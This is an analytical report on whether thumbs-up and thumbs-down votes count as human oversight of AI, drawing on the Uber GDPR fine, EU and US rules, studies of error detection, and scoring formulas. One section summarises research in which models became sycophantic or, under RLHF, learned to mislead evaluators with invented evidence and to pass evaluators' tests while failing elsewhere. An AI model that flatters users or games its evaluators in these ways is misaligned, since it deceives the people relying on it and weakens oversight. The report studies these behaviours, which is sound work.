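No regulator or court appears to have ruled directly on whether votes on AI outputs count as human oversight. The closest decision concerns customers' ratings of Uber drivers. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers incidents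 between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French data protection authority, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020. CNIL forwarded it to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated them for persistently low ratings. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) treats these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

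Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at the deactivations first, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. The published summary does not divide the amount between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, or between ratings and suspected fraud, so we cannot tell from it how much of the €825 million is for Uber's use of ratings.

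Uber disputes the decision. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations and said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

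Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported no final judicial decision. The appeal could matter a good deal because, according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

The decision implies that basing an outcome on many human judgments does not make it a human decision. Every rating came from a passenger who had ridden with the driver, but no passenger decided to deactivate anyone, and most would not have known how close a driver was to the threshold. The software added up the ratings and acted on the total. The version of the benefits office that hides answers works the same way, with caseworkers in place of passengers and a stored answer in place of a driver.

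If anything, the passengers' ratings were closer to human involvement than caseworkers' votes would be, because a rating is at least about the driver whose account is at stake. A vote on the income-limit answer is about a general rule and contains nothing about the applicant on €1,300. If rating a driver did not count as human involvement in the decision about that driver, voting on a general answer is unlikely to count as involvement in the decision about an applicant.

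This comparison has limits. Passengers rated drivers, whereas the caseworkers judge AI outputs. Deactivating an account takes away a person's income, while hiding an answer has no direct legal effect on anyone, so Article 22 of the GDPR would not restrict the hiding itself. The decision applies the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and does not interpret "human oversight" in the AI Act. In its reported statements, Uber pointed to reviews by its own staff and did not argue that the ratings supplied the human involvement. The authority may therefore never have had to address that second argument, which is the one a benefits office would want to make. If Uber wins by proving that its staff reviewed these cases, that would not show that passengers' ratings were enough.

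In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land thinks the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. A ruling on votes under the AI Act is unlikely soon because Article 14 does not apply yet. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) announces a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which might address feedback sooner.

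### Where official texts put feedback

Without a ruling, the best evidence is how legislators and regulators write about feedback. They generally treat it separately from oversight.

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The benefits office could create such a loop if it used votes to retrain the model. A caseworker reads €1,200, believes it, and upvotes it, and the model then learns from her vote that €1,200 was right. It is less clear whether a store "continues to learn" if votes change only the scores and not the model. Either way, Article 15(4) treats the influence of outputs on later inputs as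 a risk for the provider to control, which is hard to reconcile with counting every vote as a safeguard.

User feedback is more useful for monitoring systems after sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data about how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources. A log of downvotes from the benefits office would help the software company do this, especially if it showed that answers about income limits drew far more complaints than answers about housing. Even the logging version of the store could contribute data.

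But monitoring under Article 72 is the provider's duty and concerns the system's performance over time. It does not enable anyone to overrule an individual answer. A provider that only waited for votes might not satisfy Article 72 either, because "actively" suggests looking for problems as well as receiving reports.

The EDPS checklist distinguishes more explicitly between feedback and authority. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and states that it is not a formal test of compliance. Its first part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. Under "feedback loops", it asks whether affected people have an accessible way to appeal and whether the organisation uses feedback to retrain or update the system. The second part applies where overseers supervise a system and have the authority to intervene. It asks whether their task description explicitly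 mentions overriding the system, and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also asks about a maximum workload per shift and whether overseers are free from other tasks while supervising.

A caseworker who votes on an answer between appointments would not meet most of these requirements. Her job description probably does not mention overriding the AI system, nobody has limited the number of answers she should assess, and she is doing other work at the time. The specialist in the review version could meet them, but only if the office gave her the time and added the power to override the system to her job description.

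The first part of the checklist also recommends that more than one user independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Having several people vote does not by itself meet this recommendation, which is for each person to examine the same decision independently. Five caseworkers who vote on a general answer while handling five different applications have not done that, particularly if each of them could see the current score.

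The US government makes a similar separation in its rules for federal agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets out seven minimum practices for high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects in certain areas, including access to critical government services. The practices could therefore apply to an American benefits agency's AI even if a person oversees each decision.

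Three of the seven practices bear on votes:

- Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for the use.
- People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- End users and the public must have an option to submit feedback, where appropriate, and agencies must use it to inform their decisions about the AI.

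According to a footnote, each practice serves an independent purpose and can function independently of the others. An agency that installed a feedback button and read the results would meet the feedback requirement but would still have to provide oversight and appeals. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice only by determining in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, so having a feedback button is not grounds for a waiver.

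The memorandum governs only how agencies use AI and gives the public no rights. It is still useful evidence because it addresses feedback and oversight in the same document and requires both.

### The argument for counting votes

An office could reasonably argue, however, that votes and confidence adjustments are enough for a store of general answers about benefits rules, which caseworkers can check for themselves. Article 14 lets oversight measures vary with a system's risks, and the abilities it lists apply "as appropriate and proportionate". One of those abilities is to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Caseworkers have relevant knowledge, and they reverse an answer when they vote it out of the store. The EDPS checklist also accepts that lower-risk processing "may justify lighter approaches".

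The argument from proportionality is the weakest. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies only what a provider must enable overseers to do. There must still be people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and paragraph 1 still requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Even for lighter approaches, the EDPS wants oversight to be clearly defined and documented, and backed by training and technical safeguards. A button that anyone may press for any reason would not meet that description.

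The appeal to low risk is also more limited than it seems. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so an office with a low-risk store does not need to argue that votes satisfy it. If the system is high-risk, adding voters does not lower its classification. Proportionality can justify differences between high-risk systems, such as how quickly a reviewer must respond, but every high-risk system still needs human oversight.

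The claim that a vote reverses an output is stronger, but how strong depends on how many votes are needed. Suppose the software hides an answer after five downvotes. The first four caseworkers may all know that the limit is €1,400, but none of them can withdraw the wrong figure. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" to override an output. A caseworker who has to wait for four colleagues cannot do this. She can disregard the answer in her own case and look up the regulation, but she could do that without a voting button, and it does not protect the applicants her colleagues see.

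Now suppose that one downvote is enough to withdraw an answer. The office assigns oversight to all its caseworkers in writing, trains them on the model's typical errors, gives them time to check answers, and lets them halt the tool. It would then be hard to deny that the arrangement could satisfy Article 14. The opposing case is right that it makes no legal difference whether an overseer uses a thumbs-down icon or a menu labelled "withdraw". The office would have met the requirements by giving its caseworkers the duties and powers of overseers, which they would exercise by voting.

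Even then, the office would have to show that its overseers actually examine answers. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process gave them a low score. Only the successful candidate's application had meaningful human involvement. The same problem could arise with the specialist in the review version. If she withdrew whatever had a low score and left everything else alone, she would only be following the score, even though she had the authority to decide otherwise.

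Another problem arises if the store works only because caseworkers keep voting down wrong answers. The EDPS regards a need for frequent human intervention as a sign of deficient design, and says an organisation should not put such a system into production until it has dealt with the risks. A high number of successful downvotes could therefore count against the office, because it might show that the model is not good enough for the job, though it might also show that staff are alert.

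### Complaints and appeals

An applicant who has been wrongly refused can complain or appeal. This is more effective than voting because, in some circumstances, the law then obliges a competent person to look at her case again. A vote, such as clicking "No" under "Was this helpful?", creates no such obligation, and the office may do nothing more than add it to a chart.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people subject to certain solely automated decisions obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The ICO has said that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures". Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives people the same rights, along with information about the decision.

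The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft like the rest of its new guidance, says the reviewer needs much the same authority and training as the ICO expects of a person involved in the original decision. She should have access to all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and must consider any evidence the applicant adds. The organisation must respond without undue delay and within one month, or within three if the request is complex or the applicant has made several. It should keep a record of the review.

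In the benefits office example, this would give the applicant on €1,300 a way to find the error. If software refused her automatically, the office would have to explain the factors behind the refusal, so she would learn that it had used a limit of €1,200. She could send in the regulation with the correct figure, and a reviewer would have to consider it. A downvote doesn't explain the decision or let her submit evidence, and the person who reads the votes may not be able to tell which case was hers.

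California reaches a similar result. A business that makes significant decisions by machine must normally let consumers opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output and has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider relevant information that the consumer provides. A thumbs-down button would not qualify a business for this exception, because it gives the consumer no reviewer.

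An appeal does not make the original decision human, however. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London's local councils, distinguishes between human review as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and human review as a compliance task under data protection law. The ICO calls a person's part in making a decision "human involvement" and a review that the affected person requests afterwards "human intervention". Uber's statement that drivers could appeal is therefore a better answer to a complaint about missing safeguards than to the finding that software made the decisions.

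Appeals also have gaps that votes can help to fill. An applicant has to realise that something is wrong before appealing, and many would accept a refusal that cites an official-looking limit. An appeal usually concerns one decision, so the reviewer may correct this applicant's case but leave the €1,200 answer in the store for the next caseworker. The ICO recommends that organisations analyse the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. A caseworker's downvote could reveal the same fault before any applicant appeals.

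These data protection rights cover decisions made solely by automated means. If a caseworker read the wrong answer and then refused the application herself, the applicant would have to use the ordinary routes for challenging a benefits decision. Either way, an applicant who types "you refused me, but I earn €1,300 and the limit is €1,400" into a comment box is contesting a decision, and staff who file her message as feedback with the thumbs-down clicks could miss a legal deadline.

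## Can the people who give feedback tell when an output is wrong?

Votes can remove the €1,200 income limit from the benefits office's store only if caseworkers notice that the figure is wrong. We need two numbers to describe how well people notice errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they mark as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they mark as wrong. A caseworker who voted down everything she read would have a catch rate of 100 percent, but her false-alarm rate would also be 100 percent, so her votes would not show which outputs were wrong.

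Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and ordinary usage figures don't include that information. The approval rate in the Caddy pilot, for example, doesn't show how many errors the supervisors let through. Researchers therefore plant errors or use questions with known answers.

### Experts and planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The system, also named EduPanel, scores videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. The researchers recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to rate 12 videos on ten such qualities. The participants first scored every video without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with the reasons for it, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

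Before this second round, the researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and to verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. The analysis covers 26 planted errors, all of which a viewer could confirm from the video, and 80 AI scores that were right to within a point. An expert counted as catching an error if she rated her agreement at 1 or 2. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

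| | AI score was wrong | AI score was right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert marked it as wrong | 137 | 96 |
| Expert did not mark it as wrong | 175 | 864 |
| Total ratings | 312 | 960 |
| Result | Catch rate: 44% | False-alarm rate: 10% |

The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent, but they missed more than half of the errors. They did better with bigger errors, catching 29 percent of those that were two points off, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. On the 1-to-5 scale, a four-point error means the AI appeared to give the lowest score instead of the highest, or the reverse.

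The effect of a 10 percent false-alarm rate depends on how many outputs are wrong. Suppose people with these two rates check 1,000 answers from an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, about as accurate as GOV.UK Chat. They would mark 44 of the 100 wrong answers as wrong, along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. Two-thirds of their complaints would then be about correct answers, so software that lowers an answer's score after each complaint would mostly lower the scores of correct answers.

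The 44 percent figure probably doesn't apply to the benefits office. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores. An income limit is easier to check than a score for pacing, because the regulations contain one correct figure. The 44 percent figure also depends on a single researcher, who decided which scores were right after reading the AI's comments. This problem seems minor, since the experts' ability to tell wrong scores from right ones looked almost the same when Dong and colleagues used averages of the experts' own first-round scores instead.

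### Noticing an error without acting on it

The experts revised their own scores in only 21 percent of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent of cases where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own scores.

The experts' low revision rate is weak evidence of inaction, and it may partly show that they resisted bad advice. They had already scored the videos independently, so an expert who gave a video 4 for pacing and then saw the AI give it 1 was right to keep her own score. The study did not test why experts left their scores unchanged, and it gave them no way to correct the AI's score.

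Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office who remembers the right limit handles her own case correctly but may see no reason to vote, in which case the wrong answer stays in the store.

A group can also miss an error entirely, and then combining its members' votes does not catch it. The narrator of a biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells actually copy it before meiosis begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, including one who commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

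### When people bother to check

The EduPanel experts had to judge every score, but people who use AI at work or at home choose whether to check an answer. In May 2025, researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026). Seventy percent believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

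The survey also asked people to say in their own words whether they check AI results, and 890 gave a usable answer. Of these, 75 percent said they check at least some of the time, including 13 percent who said they always do, and 24 percent said they check rarely or not at all.

Some respondents check when the topic is important, the task is for work, or a mistake would embarrass them. Others check because they have caught the AI making an error before. About 11 percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot. A caseworker would probably question an income limit of €12, but a wrong limit of €1,200 looks reasonable, so she has no reason to open the regulations unless she already knows the right figure.

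People skip checking outputs when a task seems trivial, when they trust the system, or when they want to save time. One respondent explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some checked at first and stopped once they trusted the AI. This is reasonable when a system is nearly always right, but it means that experienced users of a good system may be the least likely to catch its remaining errors.

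Whether people catch an error also depends on how they check. A quarter of those who answered said they compare results with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine. Some read the output for relevance, grammar or tone, and a caseworker who did only that would not notice that the income limit was wrong.

The respondents described their own behaviour, and some may have reported what they think they ought to do. The survey also didn't test whether those who check find the errors. The 75 percent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who could catch a subtle mistake by checking.

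### Wrong answers that people like

Some faults make people rate an answer more highly. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute, without knowing that online commenters had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

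Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent higher, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The replies also affected their judgment. In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" than the others did and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

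In one experiment, researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of the replies. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from an AI, but these replies influenced their judgment just as much. So a person can give a low rating out of a general distrust of machines, without having noticed what is wrong with the answer.

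Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to look up, and compared approving replies with disapproving ones, with no neutral reply for comparison. People are presumably less emotionally invested when they ask about benefits rules. But a caseworker who types "the limit is €1,200, isn't it?" also reveals which answer she hopes for, and she may well upvote a reply that agrees with her.

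### Wrong answers that sound right

An older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or software imitating their judgments, rate highly. The researchers hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories. Each evaluator had the story, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

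Evaluators caught 59 percent of the wrong answers before the training and 35 percent after it. In a second version, the researchers trained the model on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site, and the share caught fell from 53 to 30 percent. The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved them more often. The model had begun to use selective quotation and invented evidence in its arguments for wrong answers.

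This became a well-known warning about training on feedback, but later work has weakened it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software scoring the answers during training was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The model being trained was given such short extracts that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases it could not have worked out the right answer. Under those conditions, the model could learn little except how to be persuasive.

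Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the version based on general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the model and the scoring software enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the original problem of the score rising without accuracy disappeared. The original researchers defended their design as realistic, saying that human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentioned these restrictions. They accept that models can learn to mislead people and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

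The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Its measurements of the evaluators are more useful, because the flaws concern how the model became persuasive, and the evaluators still had the story to check its answers against. They missed about two-thirds of the errors when they had three minutes to judge confident, well-argued answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this part of the study, so the result still comes from one group of evaluators and a small model from 2023.

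### Overseers who know about the fault

People can also know that an AI system has a fault and still let it affect their decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with discriminatory recommendations in an experiment on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

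Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums correctly or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest got recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, explains that the researchers told participants which type of AI they had. Those with the generic AI read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and saw which kinds of applicant it preferred,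 so they did not have to detect the bias themselves.

The warning made no measurable difference. Professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italian applicants.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and contrast it with automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own.

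This is a problem for anyone who measures oversight by the override rate, one of the figures that the Dutch data protection authority suggests monitoring. These professionals overrode the AI often, but its bias still affected their decisions. An override corrects an error only if the AI's recommendation was wrong.

The payment scheme may explain part of the result, because it rewarded people for choosing applicants who performed well but not for treating applicants fairly. The generic AI also predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, so people could earn more by following it. But professionals face similar pressure at work. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI recommendation.

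Other people have followed biased advice more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. They were given simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. The two experiments suggest different levels of trust in AI, but in both, biased advice led people to make biased choices.

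### Errors that are easy to see

People should be much better at spotting errors that have visible consequences. If an AI-written program crashes, the programmer knows something is wrong, however convincing the AI's explanation was. Her thumbs-down is then good evidence of a fault, though the fault might be in her own setup.

Wen and colleagues also ran a programming task. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. When they judged programs from the model before RLHF, they were wrong 31 percent of the time, compared with 41 to 43 percent for the people judging answers about stories. The comparison is rough because the tasks and evaluators differed, but it fits the idea that running a program helps people judge it.

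After RLHF, the students' error rate rose to 46 percent. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on other inputs. This part of the study is also flawed. Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and they have not rerun it. Still, the students' difficulty makes sense, because running a program reveals only the errors that the chosen inputs trigger.

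The wrong income limit triggers no warning. The caseworker's letter prints normally, and the applicant on €1,300 receives a refusal. People can notice an error like this only if they compare the answer with the regulation or already know the regulation.

Time and expertise can make up for this. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit established the correct answers to the questions about stories. Because their agreement defines what is correct, we can't measure how often such readers catch errors. But researchers trust them enough to use their answers as the standard, which suggests that the three-minute limit explains some of the errors people missed.

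The EduPanel experts' scores also moved closer to the reference when the AI's scores were genuine. They were 0.87 points away on average before the experts saw the AI's scores and comments, and 0.73 points away afterwards. Dong and colleagues caution that the experts may have improved partly through practice, because no group rated the videos twice without AI.

However, the expertise has to be in the subject the error is about. The people who missed the mistake about DNA had teaching experience, but at least one knew too little biology to judge it. In the benefits office, a specialist with the regulations open could correct the income limit in a minute but might miss an error about housing law.

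### Who votes at all

Participants in these experiments had to respond to each item. In most products voting is optional, and users who notice an error may not vote, so the experiments probably overstate how many errors users would report. For example, if caseworkers noticed 44 percent of errors and one in ten of those who noticed clicked thumbs-down, only 4.4 percent of encounters with a wrong answer would produce a downvote. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but an office could measure participation in its own system by dividing the number of votes by the number of answer views.

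That calculation would not reveal what the readers who gave no feedback thought. Some may have found the answer correct, others may have noticed the error and moved on, and many may never have checked. The survey by Kelley and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it reports how many people check answers, not how many rate them. Respondents liked messages saying that their feedback helps improve AI, but liking such a message is much easier than leaving feedback regularly.

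People seem more willing to give feedback when it helps them get what they want. The users in Liu and colleagues' conversation logs had a reason to type corrections because they were still waiting for a good answer. They may differ from people who leave after one bad reply without saying they are dissatisfied.

The share of negative votes can change even if nobody's judgment does, because it depends on which readers choose to vote. Suppose 100 caseworkers read the answer with the €1,200 limit, and 20 of them recognise the error while 80 believe the answer. Eight of the believers click thumbs-up. If ten of the 20 who recognise the error are annoyed enough to click thumbs-down, 56 percent of the votes are negative. If only one of them is, the figure is 11 percent.

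Which of these is more likely depends on the workplace. Annoyance might drive people to vote, particularly if the error has wasted their time. But caseworkers who already know the income limit have little reason to look it up in the store, so the people best able to catch the error may rarely see it.

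## How do votes change a stored output, and do they move it towards the truth?

When a caseworker votes on the €1,200 income limit, the software turns her vote into a new score. Whether the score moves towards the truth depends on how well voters recognise errors and on the formula that combines their votes. Even if every caseworker votes honestly, some common formulas will give a wrong answer a high score and keep it high.

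### The usual formula

A common method takes the share of upvotes and adjusts it so that a single vote cannot push the score to 0 or 1:

score = (upvotes + 1) / (votes + 2)

Answers are scored as if each started with one upvote and one downvote. A new answer has a score of 0.5, one upvote raises it to 0.67, and ten upvotes raise it to 0.92.

This formula estimates how likely the next voter is to approve the answer. People tend to read the score as the chance that the answer is right, which can be very different. Suppose caseworkers approve 80 percent of the wrong answers they vote on. The score of the €1,200 answer will then settle near 0.8 as votes come in. The benefits office hides answers that score below 0.4, so in the long run it would hide a wrong answer only if more than 60 percent of voters marked it as wrong. If voters caught the error at the 44 percent rate from the EduPanel study,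 the score would settle at about 0.56 and the answer would stay visible.

### How much one vote is worth

To calculate how likely an output is to be right, the software needs the chance that a voter approves a right output (*a*) and the chance that she approves a wrong one (*b*). The first is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and the second is 1 minus the catch rate.

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, and caseworkers vote once on each of 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. They upvote 900 of the right answers and 800 of the wrong ones. Of the 1,700 answers with an upvote, 900, or 53 percent, are right. So one upvote raises the chance that an answer is right from 50 to 53 percent, but the usual formula raises the score to 67 percent.

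The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem and is easiest to write in odds, which are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

- after an upvote, new odds = old odds × a / b
- after a downvote, new odds = old odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

In this example, an upvote multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a downvote multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or one half, so it takes nearly six upvotes to cancel one downvote. An upvote changes the odds so little because voters upvote almost every output.

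The table shows the probability that an answer is right after various votes, starting from even odds. The last column uses the EduPanel experts' rates, a 44 percent catch rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, so b is 0.56.

| Votes on the answer | Usual formula | a = 0.9, b = 0.8 | a = 0.9, b = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up | 67% | 53% | 62% |
| 10 up, all independent | 92% | 76% | 99% |
| 10 up, nine of them copied from the first | 92% | 53% | 62% |
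| 1 down | 33% | 33% | 19% |
| 8 up, 2 down | 75% | 39% | 70% |

The usual formula gives scores that are too high in some rows and too low in others, so an office could not correct them by subtracting the same amount from each. With eight upvotes and two downvotes, an answer is probably wrong if voters catch 20 percent of errors and probably right if they catch 44 percent. The office would need to know what share of errors voters catch to tell which is the case.

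Votes can be informative even when voters are poor at catching errors. If b is 0.8, a wrong answer with 100 independent votes typically gets about 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The usual formula gives it 79 percent, but the odds rule gives it about 1 percent, because a right answer would rarely get so many downvotes. With these rates, votes count in an answer's favour only if more than about 85 percent of them are upvotes. With the EduPanel rates, the threshold is about 76 percent.

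### The starting point

The usual formula also starts every answer at 50 percent, which is too low for a good assistant. Suppose 90 percent of the assistant's answers are right, as with GOV.UK Chat, so the odds before any vote are 9 to 1. After one downvote, the answer is still 82 percent likely to be right if b is 0.8, or 67 percent likely with the EduPanel rates. The usual formula gives 33 percent, which is below the office's threshold, so the software hides the answer and caseworkers can no longer see it to vote it back up.

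The office could instead start each answer at 0.9, for example with (upvotes + 9) / (votes + 10). One downvote would then lower the score only to 0.82, but a wrong answer would need 13 downvotes in a row to fall below 0.4. Under the odds rule, it would need four in a row if b is 0.8, and two with the EduPanel rates. Changing the starting point therefore replaces one problem with another, because the usual formula still gives a downvote the same weight however rarely people cast one.

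### When upvotes are evidence of error

If voters approve wrong outputs more often than right ones, b is larger than a, and each upvote lowers the chance that the answer is right. This could happen when the truth is inconvenient. Suppose the correct answer to a question about paperwork lists five required documents, and 70 percent of voters approve it, while 80 percent approve a wrong answer that lists only one. Ten independent upvotes would then lower the chance that an answer is right from 50 to 21 percent, but the usual formula would still give 92 percent.

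The experiments on sycophancy suggest that people may vote for a false answer when they hope for a particular reply. This is less likely for most benefits rules, since caseworkers have no obvious reason to prefer a false income limit to a true one.

Subtle errors are a more serious problem, because the catch rate is an average and some errors are much harder to notice than others. Suppose voters catch 20 percent of wrong answers on average but only 5 percent of those that look as plausible as €1,200. For these answers b is 0.95, higher than the 0.9 for right answers. After 100 votes, a plausible wrong answer might have 95 upvotes and five downvotes. Software that applied the odds rule with the average catch rate would calculate that the answer was more than 99.9 percent likely to be right. Further votes would raise that figure and make the error harder to correct.

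### Answers that nobody votes on

These calculations assume that people vote. Suppose the €1,200 answer is read 500 times, 1 percent of readers vote, and voters catch 20 percent of errors. Each reading then has a 0.2 percent chance (0.01 × 0.2) of leading to a downvote, and the chance that the answer gets no downvotes is 0.998^500, or about 37 percent. If voters caught 44 percent of errors, that chance would still be 11 percent.

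The first downvote arrives after 500 readings on average, and the office would need about 1,500 readings for a 95 percent chance of at least one. If the software waits for five downvotes before hiding the answer, that takes 2,500 readings on average, and each reading could lead to a wrongful refusal.

A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a correct answer would get through 500 readings without a downvote about 61 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the wrong one. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong at the start, 500 readings without a downvote raise the probability that it is right to only 62 percent. These figures assume that readers who notice an error are as likely to vote as anyone else.

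### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that gives a reason to trust large numbers of votes. It applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter must have the same chance of being right, that chance must be above one half, and voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

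If 90 percent of the benefits office's answers are right and caseworkers vote with the EduPanel rates, they judge about 85 percent of all answers correctly, which easily meets the basic condition about competence. But they do so mainly by approving answers that were right anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a more demanding version of the theorem, under which a judge in a criminal case must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Caseworkers would likewise have to be right more than half the time about wrong answers as well as about right ones, but they catch only 44 percent of the wrong answers.

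Adding voters then makes a majority less likely to catch the error. One caseworker has a 44 percent chance of marking the €1,200 answer as wrong. A majority of 11 independent voters would do so about 34 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 11 percent.
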